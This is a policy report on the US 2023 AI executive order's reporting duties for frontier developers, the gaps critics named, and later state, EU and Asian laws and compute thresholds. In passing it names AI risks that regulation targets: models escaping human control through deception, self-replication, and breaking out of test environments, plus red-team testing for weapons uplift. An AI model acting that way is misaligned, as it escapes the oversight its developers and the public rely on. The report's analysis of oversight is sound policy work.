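# Frontier AI risks left unregulated by the 2023 US executive order, and which later laws address them

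## What the 2023 order required of frontier AI developers and where it stopped

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and most of this one told them to write guidance, commission studies or hire specialists. Neil Chilson, a witness before Congress in March 2024, put the number of separate requirements at 136, according to The Washington Times (2024). Few applied to private companies. The main exception was section 4.2, which required developers of the most powerful AI models to tell the federal government what they were training, how they guarded it and what their safety tests had found.

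Beyond that, developers had almost no obligations. Commentators concerned with AI safety pointed out that the order did not require developers to report incidents, monitor models after release, follow rules when using a model inside the company, or meet a binding security standard for model weights, and that it did not make them liable for harm. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since passed laws on some of these points.

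### Models, weights, compute and red teams

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It consists of an enormous set of numbers called weights. When a user types a question, software turns the words into numbers, multiplies and adds them with the weights through many layers, and turns the result back into words. Developers set the weights through training, in which they run huge amounts of text or other data through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model on other machines, out of reach of the developer's filters and monitoring.

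Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Regulators favor it as a measure because a company can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. It is only a proxy for capability and risk, since a dangerous model can come from a small but well-designed training run, and a large run can produce a mediocre one.

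Red-team testing means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. For example, testers might pose as amateurs who want to culture a pathogen and record how much useful help the model gives them. The order's definition covered any structured effort of this kind, often carried out in a controlled setting and with the developer.

The order called the models it targeted "dual-use foundation models". To qualify, a model had to be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data, with no human labels), contain at least tens of billions of parameters, and work across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding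 and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model that met these criteria counted even if its developer added safeguards, such as a filter against requests for help building a weapon.

### The reports that section 4.2 demanded

Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require ongoing reports from companies developing potential dual-use foundation models or "demonstrating an intent" to develop them.

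Clause (A) of section 4.2(a)(i) required a company to report any current or planned activity related to training, developing or producing such a model, along with the physical and digital measures protecting the training process from sophisticated attackers. The concern is tampering as well as theft, because someone who can alter a training run can alter what the model learns.

Clause (B) covered the weights. Companies had to report who owned and possessed them, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them.

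Clause (C) required companies to report red-team results and any steps they had taken in response to meet their safety objectives. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, was to write guidance on how to run these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-team testing they had conducted on four subjects: lowering the barrier to biological weapons, discovering and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's potential to replicate or spread itself.

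Section 4.2(a)(ii) reached further than AI developers. Any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster had to report its existence, its location and its total computing power. (A separate provision, section 4.2(c), told Commerce to propose rules making cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models on American machines.)

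Regulators cannot easily apply a definition that depends on what a model might do after modification, so section 4.2(b) required the Commerce Secretary to set technical conditions and provided interim thresholds. The threshold for general models was 10^26 operations used in training, which three American states later adopted in their own laws. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, and a speed of 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters.

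Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a law firm's note from November 2023, cites a top speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of the time. At that rate, a cluster needed about 50,000 H100s to be reportable. Running at its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or eleven and a half days. Real training runs fall well short of that speed, so they take longer.

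On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, companies would notify its Bureau of Industry and Security of any qualifying activity planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The proposal also changed some of the numbers.

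| Trigger | Interim rule, October 2023 | Commerce proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General model | More than 10^26 operations in training | Same |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations in training | Same figure, moved to a separate survey |
| Computing cluster | More than 100 gigabits per second between machines in a single data center, and a maximum of 10^20 operations per second | More than 300 gigabits per second, no single-site condition, and a maximum above 10^20 operations per second |

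The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the 10^26 line. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) had named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as companies that would have to disclose. So the duties applied mostly to the next generation of models, and the clause about planned training was more important than it first appears.

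### A duty to describe

Section 4.2(a) only required companies to provide "information, reports, or records". A company had to describe the measures that protected its model weights, but no provision set a minimum standard for those measures. A company that kept its weights on a poorly secured server could comply in full by reporting this. If a red team found that a model gave real help with a pathogen, the developer had to report the finding and any mitigation it had chosen to make. It did not have to mitigate the risk, delay the release or wait for a response from the government.

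Section 4.2 imposed reporting requirements but never ordered anyone to run a test. Some accounts overstate this, including one by the Mercatus Center, a research center that studies regulation, which wrote that the section imposed "testing and reporting requirements". The interim clause covered only tests that a company had conducted, so a developer that had run none had no results to send. The position after NIST's guidance is a little less clear, because the clause then referred to performance in "relevant" testing based on that guidance, and one could argue that this wording presupposed such testing. Commerce's 2024 proposal would have had the bureau ask about results, also without prescribing tests.

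Reporting can still be useful. An official who learns of a record training run months in advance can consult experts and ask questions before the model exists. A company that has to describe its security to the government has some reason to improve it first. These effects depend on officials following up and companies caring what officials think, neither of which was legally required.

### The nearest thing to each missing duty

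The order did not require developers to tell anyone if a thief copied a model's weights or a model broke out of its test environment. Its only real incident system was for health care. Section 8(b)(iv) gave the Department of Health and Human Services a year to set up an AI safety program with Patient Safety Organizations, which work with hospitals on a voluntary basis to learn from medical errors. The program was to agree on a common way to identify clinical errors caused by AI, such as a misread scan, draw up specifications for a central repository of harmful incidents, and use the evidence to develop recommendations and informal guidelines.

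Commerce's 2024 proposal came somewhat closer to requiring accident reports. Its list of topics for the bureau's questions ended with a catch-all for other information on safety, reliability or national security risks. The order's own list had no such item. The bureau could have used it to ask about accidents, but developers would still have been answering a quarterly questionnaire, with no duty to report an accident when it happened.

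**Monitoring after release.** The Biden administration listed "post-deployment performance monitoring" among the order's general principles as a way to help AI systems work as intended, but those principles guided federal agencies and put no duty on developers. The operative provisions dealt with the use of AI by parties other than its developers. Section 10.1(b)(iv) called for minimum practices, including continuous monitoring and evaluation, where agencies' own AI affected people's rights or safety, with national security systems excluded. The health department's strategic plan was to cover long-term safety and real-world performance in its own sector. A benefits office might therefore have had to monitor how a chatbot treated its applicants, while the company that built the underlying model had no duty to monitor how millions of other customers used it.

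**Models used inside the company.** The order's duties applied to training a model and possessing its weights, whether or not the model was released. They therefore covered models that no outsider had used, and even models that were only planned. Commerce's proposed definition of training included later fine-tuning as well as the first long run over raw data.

The order set no rules for how a developer used such a model. A developer could use an unreleased system to write the company's own software, or give it wide access to internal networks, without meeting any conditions. It is arguable whether the developer had to report these uses. Using a model to help build its successor is plausibly an activity "related to" developing a dual-use foundation model, and on that reading clause (A) covered it. It is harder to read the clause as covering a model that handles the company's email.

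The order required developers to describe how they protected model weights, but otherwise offered only voluntary guidance on securing them. Section 4.1 gave NIST 270 days to produce, among other things, a companion to its Secure Software Development Framework covering generative AI and dual-use foundation models. The stated aim was to promote "consensus industry standards", which are voluntary. For weights that developers choose to publish, the order commissioned a consultation and a report to the president.

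For critical infrastructure, by contrast, section 4.3 told officials to write AI safety guidelines for owners and operators and then take steps to mandate them "through regulatory or other appropriate action". Power grids and banks already had regulators with the authority to do that, but frontier developers had no regulator of their own, and a president cannot create one by executive order. The order also told the Department of Homeland Security only to recommend ways of regulating the training, deployment, publication or use of models that raised chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers.

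The order did less on **liability** than on the other four areas. It affirmed that existing consumer protection law applied to AI and encouraged regulators to use the powers they had. It gave an injured person no new claim against a developer, and under section 13(c) it created no right enforceable in court against the government "or any other person".

### What the law allowed a president to do

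The 2023 order could not have created a new right to sue under federal law, because only Congress can do that. Section 13(c), under which the order creates no such right, is a standard clause in executive orders, and Trump's order revoking the 2023 order ends with the same one. Any claims people had against AI companies in 2023 came from existing law.

The reporting duties also needed a basis in statute, and Biden used the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to let presidents steer private industry for national defense. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes two parts of the act. Title I lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other orders and, on a broad reading, compel companies to accept contracts. Biden used only Title VII, which lets the government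 gather information.

Section 705 of the act, listed in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, gives the president broad power to obtain reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony as needed to administer the act. A 2003 amendment specified that this includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Anyone who willfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is negligible for a company that spends billions on computing, but the prison term is more serious.

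Under the act, officials may not publish information that a company has asked them to keep confidential unless the president finds that secrecy would harm the national defense. The Attorney General also controls all litigation under it. Outsiders therefore had no right to read the reports and could not sue if a company failed to file one.

Critics thought even this went too far. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, a member from South Carolina called the reporting regime illegal and cited a letter from 20 state attorneys general to the Commerce Secretary arguing that it lacked legal authority. The member also objected that the act exists for war and emergencies, whereas AI is permanent, so the new powers had no natural end. In The Washington Times, Chilson argued that Biden had turned a law about production into a way to monitor an entire industry for unrelated risks.

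The point about emergencies is weaker than Chilson's, since section 705 does not require an emergency and applies for as long as the act is in force. Commerce tried to answer Chilson's point in the Federal Register by tying each question to defense supply. The department argued that makers of aircraft, sensors and security software would need frontier models to stay competitive, and that the government had to know whether those models were reliable and hard to sabotage. It said the government also had to prepare the defense industry for enemies who used such models. This argument is persuasive for questions about cybersecurity and reliability, but the link to defense production is weaker for a question about whether a model can copy itself.

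A president would have had a much weaker legal basis for ordering companies to change their conduct. Rozenshtein describes the broader Title I powers as largely untested, with the power to allocate goods and services barely used since the Korean War, and it is unsettled whether they can force a company to supply something it does not already make. He was writing about a Pentagon threat in 2026 to make the AI company Anthropic drop its usage restrictions, but similar doubts would apply to using Title I to impose a security standard or delay a release. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a review by the Institute for Law & AI, ranked the Defense Production Act among the more promising of the available powers, but concluded that a robust system of oversight would almost certainly need new legislation.

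### Revocation

A president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders, and Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). It revoked 78 orders and memoranda, with Biden's AI order listed as item 59. The opening statement of reasons covered diversity programs, the border, climate policy and the economy, but included no reason specific to AI. Trump also told two senior policy advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate.

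The revocation ended the reporting duties after less than fifteen months, without action by Congress or a court, and left the text of the Defense Production Act unchanged. Trump's own order on advanced models, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, relies on voluntary cooperation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it invites developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before its release to other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies.

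## The missing duties critics named, and how to test whether a law supplies them

Several writers named the five missing duties, mostly in papers about regulating frontier AI in general. Two of those papers first appeared in the months before Biden signed the order. People who responded to the order itself tended to complain more broadly that the government could learn of a danger and still have no power to act on it.

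### What researchers had asked for

The more detailed of the two papers is *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023 by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues. Its 24 authors, who did not all endorse every claim in it, worked at universities, think tanks, a law firm and several AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that frontier models need their own rules because dangerous abilities can emerge without warning, developers struggle to stop misuse once a model is widely available, and capabilities spread fast. For example, when Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMa model in February 2023, users posted them on several websites within a week.

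Critics wanted a process for writing safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and a means of making developers comply. The order's reporting duties gave regulators some of that visibility, and NIST's guidance was a start on standards, but the order did almost nothing about compliance.

The paper's details include four of the five duties. Governments could make companies report accidents above a certain severity. Developers should keep monitoring a model after release, because new techniques can give it abilities that nobody saw in testing, and should repeat the risk assessment if they learn something significant. If the first assessment was inconclusive, they might monitor the model for about 12 months before treating it as free of severe risk.

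To address both theft and internal deployment, Anderljung and colleagues suggested that governments might need to license the development of frontier models as well as their release. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and companies often use models internally first. Some models may never go on sale, because the developer would rather use them to create other products. The conditions of a development license could include protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. Liability for harm is not among the paper's building blocks or proposed safety standards.

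It does appear in the other paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, first posted in October 2023 and published in *Science* in May 2024. The *Science* version calls for governments to hold developers legally accountable for harms that the developers could reasonably foresee and prevent. These include harms that foreseeably result from releasing a powerful system whose behavior the developer cannot predict, so a company could not excuse itself just by saying that it had not expected the model's behavior. The paper also calls for mandatory incident reporting and, for exceptionally capable future systems, security that could withstand state-backed hackers.

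They said less about the other two duties. The closest they came to monitoring after release was a register of key information about frontier systems throughout their life cycle. On internal deployment, they complained that government initiatives in several countries often left out systems still in research and development. That complaint fits the order poorly, because the order's reporting duties did cover such systems.

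The *Science* version came out after the order, so it also contains some direct criticism of it. Bengio and colleagues cited the order and the EU AI Act when they wrote that governments should do more than make companies report "voluntary or underspecified model evaluations" shortly before release. They wanted outside auditors to have deep access to a model from the start of development. They also wanted each developer to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its plans keep risks within acceptable limits. A regulator would then no longer have to prove that a model was dangerous.

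Other proposals were less specific. Five days before the order, the campaign groups Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute asked congressional leaders for a federal licensing system in an open letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023). Developers would have to show that an advanced system was safe and that its benefits outweighed its risks before releasing it. The letter also mentioned rules for after release but gave no details. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) lists requirements that governments could impose on frontier developers, starting with risk assessments, then safety and security measures. These proposals imply that the order left gaps, but they are not criticisms of it.

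### How critics responded to the order

Before the order's text was public, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus read the White House fact sheet and concluded, in *First take on the White House Executive Order on AI*, that a company could release a product with clear risks as long as it told the government about them. He wanted a process closer to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines, with independent scientists reviewing the evidence. The full text confirmed that the order had no approval step.

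Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, similarly wrote in its annotated copy of the order, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), that Biden had not addressed what would happen if officials found a company's safety measures inadequate. Axios' *What's in Biden's AI executive order — and what's not* (2023) raised the same question about bad test results, and noted that the order had no licensing system even though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had supported one.

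The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, was more positive. In its *AI Safety Newsletter #25*, it welcomed the insight officials would gain into AI development, including how companies protected their model weights from theft. But it warned that companies would not have to adopt effective safety practices. It also called for binding commitments to stop companies from releasing unsafe systems, though in that passage it was discussing voluntary codes more broadly.

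An op-ed in DC Journal pointed out that the order did not require red-teaming and set no minimum standard for the safety measures a company adopted after it. This could have discouraged testing, since a company that ran no tests had no embarrassing results to report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz shared that worry in a survey of responses, *Reactions to the Executive Order*, but thought an empty report would look bad enough to push companies to test.

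Mowshowitz also described liability and licensing as conspicuously missing, although he approved of the order on the whole. In *On the Executive Order*, a close reading of the text, he summed up the rule for anyone training a very large model: report it, describe your precautions, and then "do what you want". He saw a risk that people would mistake the order for real action and feel less need for anything further.

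Direct criticism of the order therefore covers much less of the list than the general proposals do.

| Duty | General proposals | Reactions to the order |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Anderljung and colleagues; Bengio and colleagues | None |
| Monitoring after release | Anderljung and colleagues; Future of Life Institute, in general terms; Bengio and colleagues, indirectly | None |
| Rules for internal deployment | Anderljung and colleagues; Bengio and colleagues, indirectly | None |
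| Security standard for weights | Anderljung and colleagues; Bengio and colleagues | Center for AI Safety and Mowshowitz, by implication |
| Liability | Bengio and colleagues | Mowshowitz |

Critics most often said the order lacked a power to block a release, which is not on the list. Legislators have since shown more interest in some of the narrower duties. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) compared nine state, international and industry frameworks and found security measures in nearly all of them and incident reporting in many.

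### The case against binding rules

Some people welcomed the omissions. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani considered the order good news on paper for developers who publish their weights, partly because it did not require licenses.

Others thought there was not yet enough evidence to justify binding rules. Scharre himself called the three dangers in the order's definition somewhat speculative, though he saw early signs of such abilities in the best models. Katie Link, whom Mowshowitz quoted, argued that lack of know-how was not the main obstacle to making a biological weapon, because the laboratory work remained slow, expensive and unpredictable. Even Anderljung and colleagues warned that premature rules could lock in poor methods and burden AI safety research, and they thought licensing might be excessive for the models of 2023. Caleb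 Withers, also writing for CNAS, observed that people's views on regulation often depend on how soon they expect AI to pose an acute threat to national security.

This is a good argument against writing a detailed technical standard too early, but it applies poorly to incident reporting, which would produce some of the missing evidence and can begin before people agree on how dangerous the models are.

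The more radical critics objected even to the reports. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued that governments should regulate applications and leave the underlying technology alone. *White House Moves to Regulate AI*, an article from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, listed underwriting tools, medical devices and self-driving vehicles as suitable targets. Ng also expected that small companies would cross any fixed compute threshold as computers improved, and that reporting duties would grow heavier. Reason reported that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared a "death by a thousand cuts" as agencies issued more rules. The trade group NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, told The Washington Times (2023) that it preferred better enforcement of existing law.

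Ng's point about thresholds is fair, but Biden had already told the Commerce Secretary to update them regularly. Mowshowitz replied that limits on applications would require officials to watch what every user asked a general model to do, and that nobody could enforce them once the weights were public. That argument is persuasive for frontier models, but it does not address an example from Jim Fan of Nvidia, who pointed out that someone could mount a gun on a robot dog and guide it with a vision model of under 100 million parameters, far too small for the order to reach. Fan's example is a reason to regulate dangerous applications as well, but it does not show that a company spending tens of millions of dollars on a training run cannot afford to report on it.

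### Five questions to ask of any law

A statute can mention "security" or "incidents" and still constrain developers very little. Five questions help determine whether it creates a real duty.

1. Who is covered? A law may define its targets by training compute, revenue, capability or some mixture of these. The order relied mainly on compute. Scharre cited leaked information that GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, a fifth of the threshold. He put the doubling time for the largest models at roughly ten months, and at that pace a fivefold increase takes about 23 months. O'Reilly's *Preliminary Thoughts on the White House Executive Order on AI* became far less favorable in an update, which noted that the order would not affect services such as ChatGPT.

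2. What triggers the duty? It could be a date, an event such as a theft, or a test result. Bengio and colleagues wanted strict requirements to take effect automatically when AI reached certain levels of capability. Triggers of this kind work only if someone has to look for them. A developer that never checks for break-ins may never have one to report.

3. What must be done? The developer may have to describe its practices, write a plan and follow it, or meet a standard that someone else has set. Broad principles age better than technical rules, as Vivek Chilukuri noted for CNAS, but they are also more ambiguous. A company required only to take "reasonable" care has a lot of room to argue.

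4. Who checks? Anderljung and colleagues suggested that regulators might need powers to demand information, inspect sites and require audits. They would also need expert staff, or they could end up depending on the companies they oversee.

5. What follows a breach? Possibilities include a fine, loss of a license, public naming and a lawsuit. The order had one fairly strong sanction, which the DC Journal op-ed held up as a model: biology labs that ignored the government's rules on buying synthetic DNA would lose federal life-science funding.

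### The test applied to weight protection

Clause (B) of section 4.2(a)(i) required companies that were developing a dual-use foundation model, or had shown an intent to do so, to report on the possession and protection of model weights. It did not cover a cloud provider that only stored another company's weights, although the weights could be stolen from the provider too. A provider with a large enough computing cluster had to report the cluster's location and computing power, but not how it protected a customer's weights.

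Developing the model triggered the company's duty to keep the government informed "on an ongoing basis". A theft did not trigger a deadline for reporting it. At most, one could argue that a thief "possesses" the weights, so a company that knew of the theft had to mention it in its next routine report.

An exchange in Mowshowitz's survey illustrates how little the company had to do. One critic of the order had claimed that it effectively banned large open models, because this clause required developers to report how they protected their weights. Mowshowitz answered that the developer need only send an email saying that its protective measure was to post the weights on a file-sharing network. That would have been enough, because the clause required only a truthful description.

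The Commerce Department received the reports, and the Defense Production Act allowed the government to inspect premises. An inspector could therefore check whether a company had described its security accurately, but had no standard for judging whether that security was good enough.

A company that willfully refused to report risked penalties under the Defense Production Act, but the order imposed no penalty on a company that reported weak protection.

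To turn clause (B) into a security standard, a drafter would first have to answer the third question, how strong the protection must be. Bengio and colleagues offered one answer, resistance to state-level hackers, which is demanding and hard to verify. The drafter would then need to find someone who can test whether a company has met the standard, and set a penalty large enough to matter to a frontier developer. It would also make sense to extend the duty to anyone who stores a copy.

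## Which developers and models the later laws cover, and who enforces them

Within each of the later laws, three of the five test questions have the same answer for every duty: who is covered, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach. California, New York and Illinois define a frontier developer in almost identical words, leave most enforcement to the state attorney general and cap the main penalties at $1 million or $3 million per violation. The EU AI Act covers many more models, and a large company that breaks it could be fined hundreds of millions of dollars.

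### From SB 1047 to three state laws

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. According to CSIS, it applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million to train, and to fine-tuned versions that took at least 10^25 operations and $10 million. It also placed duties on auditors and operators of computing clusters, and included a "kill switch" provision for shutting a model down completely. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome.

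Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 after strong opposition from industry. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts, who published their recommendations in June 2025, and Wiener used SB 53 to put them into law. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor", with transparency as its main tool. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

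SB 53 did not solve the problem Newsom had complained about. It kept the 10^26 threshold, had no lower tier for fine-tuned models and added a revenue test, so in some respects it focuses even more on the largest companies. One draft would have required the attorney general to propose new legislation if smaller developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk. Legislators dropped that clause and kept only a finding, in the law's preamble, that such legislation may one day be necessary.

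New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. An earlier version had its own cost tests and a separate tier for distilled models, smaller models trained to imitate a larger one's output. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. She signed the final text on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

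Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a client note from another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as sharing one template. SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers have until 1 January 2028 to publish a frontier AI framework and begin audits.

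### Two tiers of developer

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

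Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a frontier model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish a frontier AI framework and send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments.

The penalties in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that conceals a critical safety incident breaks the law without being subject to its penalties. Legislators presumably wanted to spare small businesses, but a company that can afford 10^26 operations is hardly small. Under the revenue test, a company that raises billions from investors and sells nothing could also train the most capable model in the world without having to write a framework. Drafters could avoid this by using spending on computing as an alternative to revenue.

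The generality requirement excludes specialized models. A model that only designs proteins would probably not count as a foundation model, however much computing went into it. Biden's order set a lower threshold for biological models, but none of the three state laws does.

Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* points out that the RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, whereas SB 53 has no such limit. A chatbot that New Yorkers can use would seem to meet the RAISE Act's location requirement. New York also exempts academic research at its accredited universities.

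The laws also differ slightly on models still in training. In California and New York, a company counts as a frontier developer if it has started a training run and "intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) omits the words about intention. A court might well reach the same result, because the act covers a person who "initiates the training" of a frontier model, but the California wording is clearer.

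### The European Union and Asia

The EU AI Act has no revenue test. Developers of models trained with about 10^23 operations or more have basic documentation and copyright duties. At 10^25 operations, the act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The European Commission's AI Office can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk, a power that would have addressed Newsom's objection to SB 1047. The act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

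CSIS used estimates from the research group Epoch AI to compare how many models the thresholds would cover. As of May 2026, Epoch counted three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. On those figures, the EU's strictest tier would cover about six times as many models as the state laws. Epoch has to estimate because most developers do not publish their training compute.

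The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has a threshold similar to that of the American laws, with safety duties starting at 10^26 operations. Its maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

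China has no compute threshold. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration. Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act requires companies to cooperate with government policy but sets no penalties. The United Kingdom has relied on voluntary testing by its AI Security Institute, although the government said in 2024 that it would legislate for the most powerful models.

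| Law | Models and developers covered | Dates | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | General models above 10^26 operations; framework duties only above $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, with a link to New York | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services for registration | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for failing to register |
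| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Attorney General; Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security for registration | Same as New York |
| EU AI Act | Basic duties from 10^23 operations; systemic-risk duties from 10^25 or by designation | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
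| South Korea AI Basic Act | Safety duties from 10^26 operations | 22 January 2026, with a grace period for fines | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won |

### How to count operations

A common rule of thumb is that training compute equals 6 × parameters × training tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to produce a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many frontier models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only these active parameters.

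Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^12 (one trillion) active parameters on 1.5 × 10^13 (15 trillion) tokens:

6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations

A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would be at nine times the EU's systemic-risk threshold and 10% below the American one. EU law would require its developer to assess risks, report incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The developer would have no obligations under the California, New York and Illinois laws if it had never trained a larger model.

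That can change after the first training run, because all three state laws also count the computing the developer uses for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications." In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. If the developer in the example used another 1.5 × 10^25 operations on this, the total would reach 1.05 × 10^26 and the model would become a frontier model. A developer that builds each new version by training the last one further must also keep adding to the same total, even if it gives the product a new name.

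Some cases remain unclear. Reinforcement learning involves generating huge numbers of trial answers, which the rule of thumb leaves out but the natural reading of the statutes includes. The treatment of synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, is less clear. A recital in the EU AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, but the state laws do not mention it. Distillation is probably a gap too. If a company trains a small model from scratch on a large model's output, the large model's training compute does not obviously count toward the small model's total.

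Another gap appears when two companies each do part of the training. Suppose one trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and an unrelated company uses 2 × 10^25 operations to improve it. The improved model has taken 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, enough to make it a frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power that the person has used or intends to use, and neither company has used enough. On a literal reading, the model would have no frontier developer. Illinois's wording is vaguer and might cover the second company.

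### Claude models below the threshold

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, quoted the further statement that many used "considerably less" and relayed a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figures include reinforcement learning and other later training.

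This does not exempt Anthropic from the state laws. Someone replying in the same thread noted that "most" does not cover every model, so the company's largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 operations. One such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, and its revenue is far above $500 million.

But most of the duties apply to individual models. A Claude model below the threshold is not a frontier model, however capable it is, so Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report when releasing it, cover it in the frontier AI framework or report a critical safety incident involving it. California and Illinois encourage but do not require incident reports about smaller models. California's whistleblower protections are broader and cover dangers from any foundation model, as long as the employer is a frontier developer.

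The totals under the statutes could be higher than Anthropic's. If the company counted only the new training for each version, the statutes would require it to add the compute already used for an earlier version. This could push some models over the threshold, but outsiders can't tell which.

Andrew Ng worried that a fixed threshold would catch too many companies, but Anthropic's figures suggest that more efficient training can keep some of the best models below the threshold. The EU is less exposed to this problem because its threshold is ten times lower and the AI Office can designate models that fall below it.

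The states will find it harder to update their definitions. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the state's definitions. It must consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered, and whether a company can tell before training starts that it will be covered. But only the legislature can change the threshold. New York's regulator can write rules to implement the RAISE Act, though it would struggle to justify replacing a figure fixed in the statute. Illinois officials do not have to recommend changes until January 2029.

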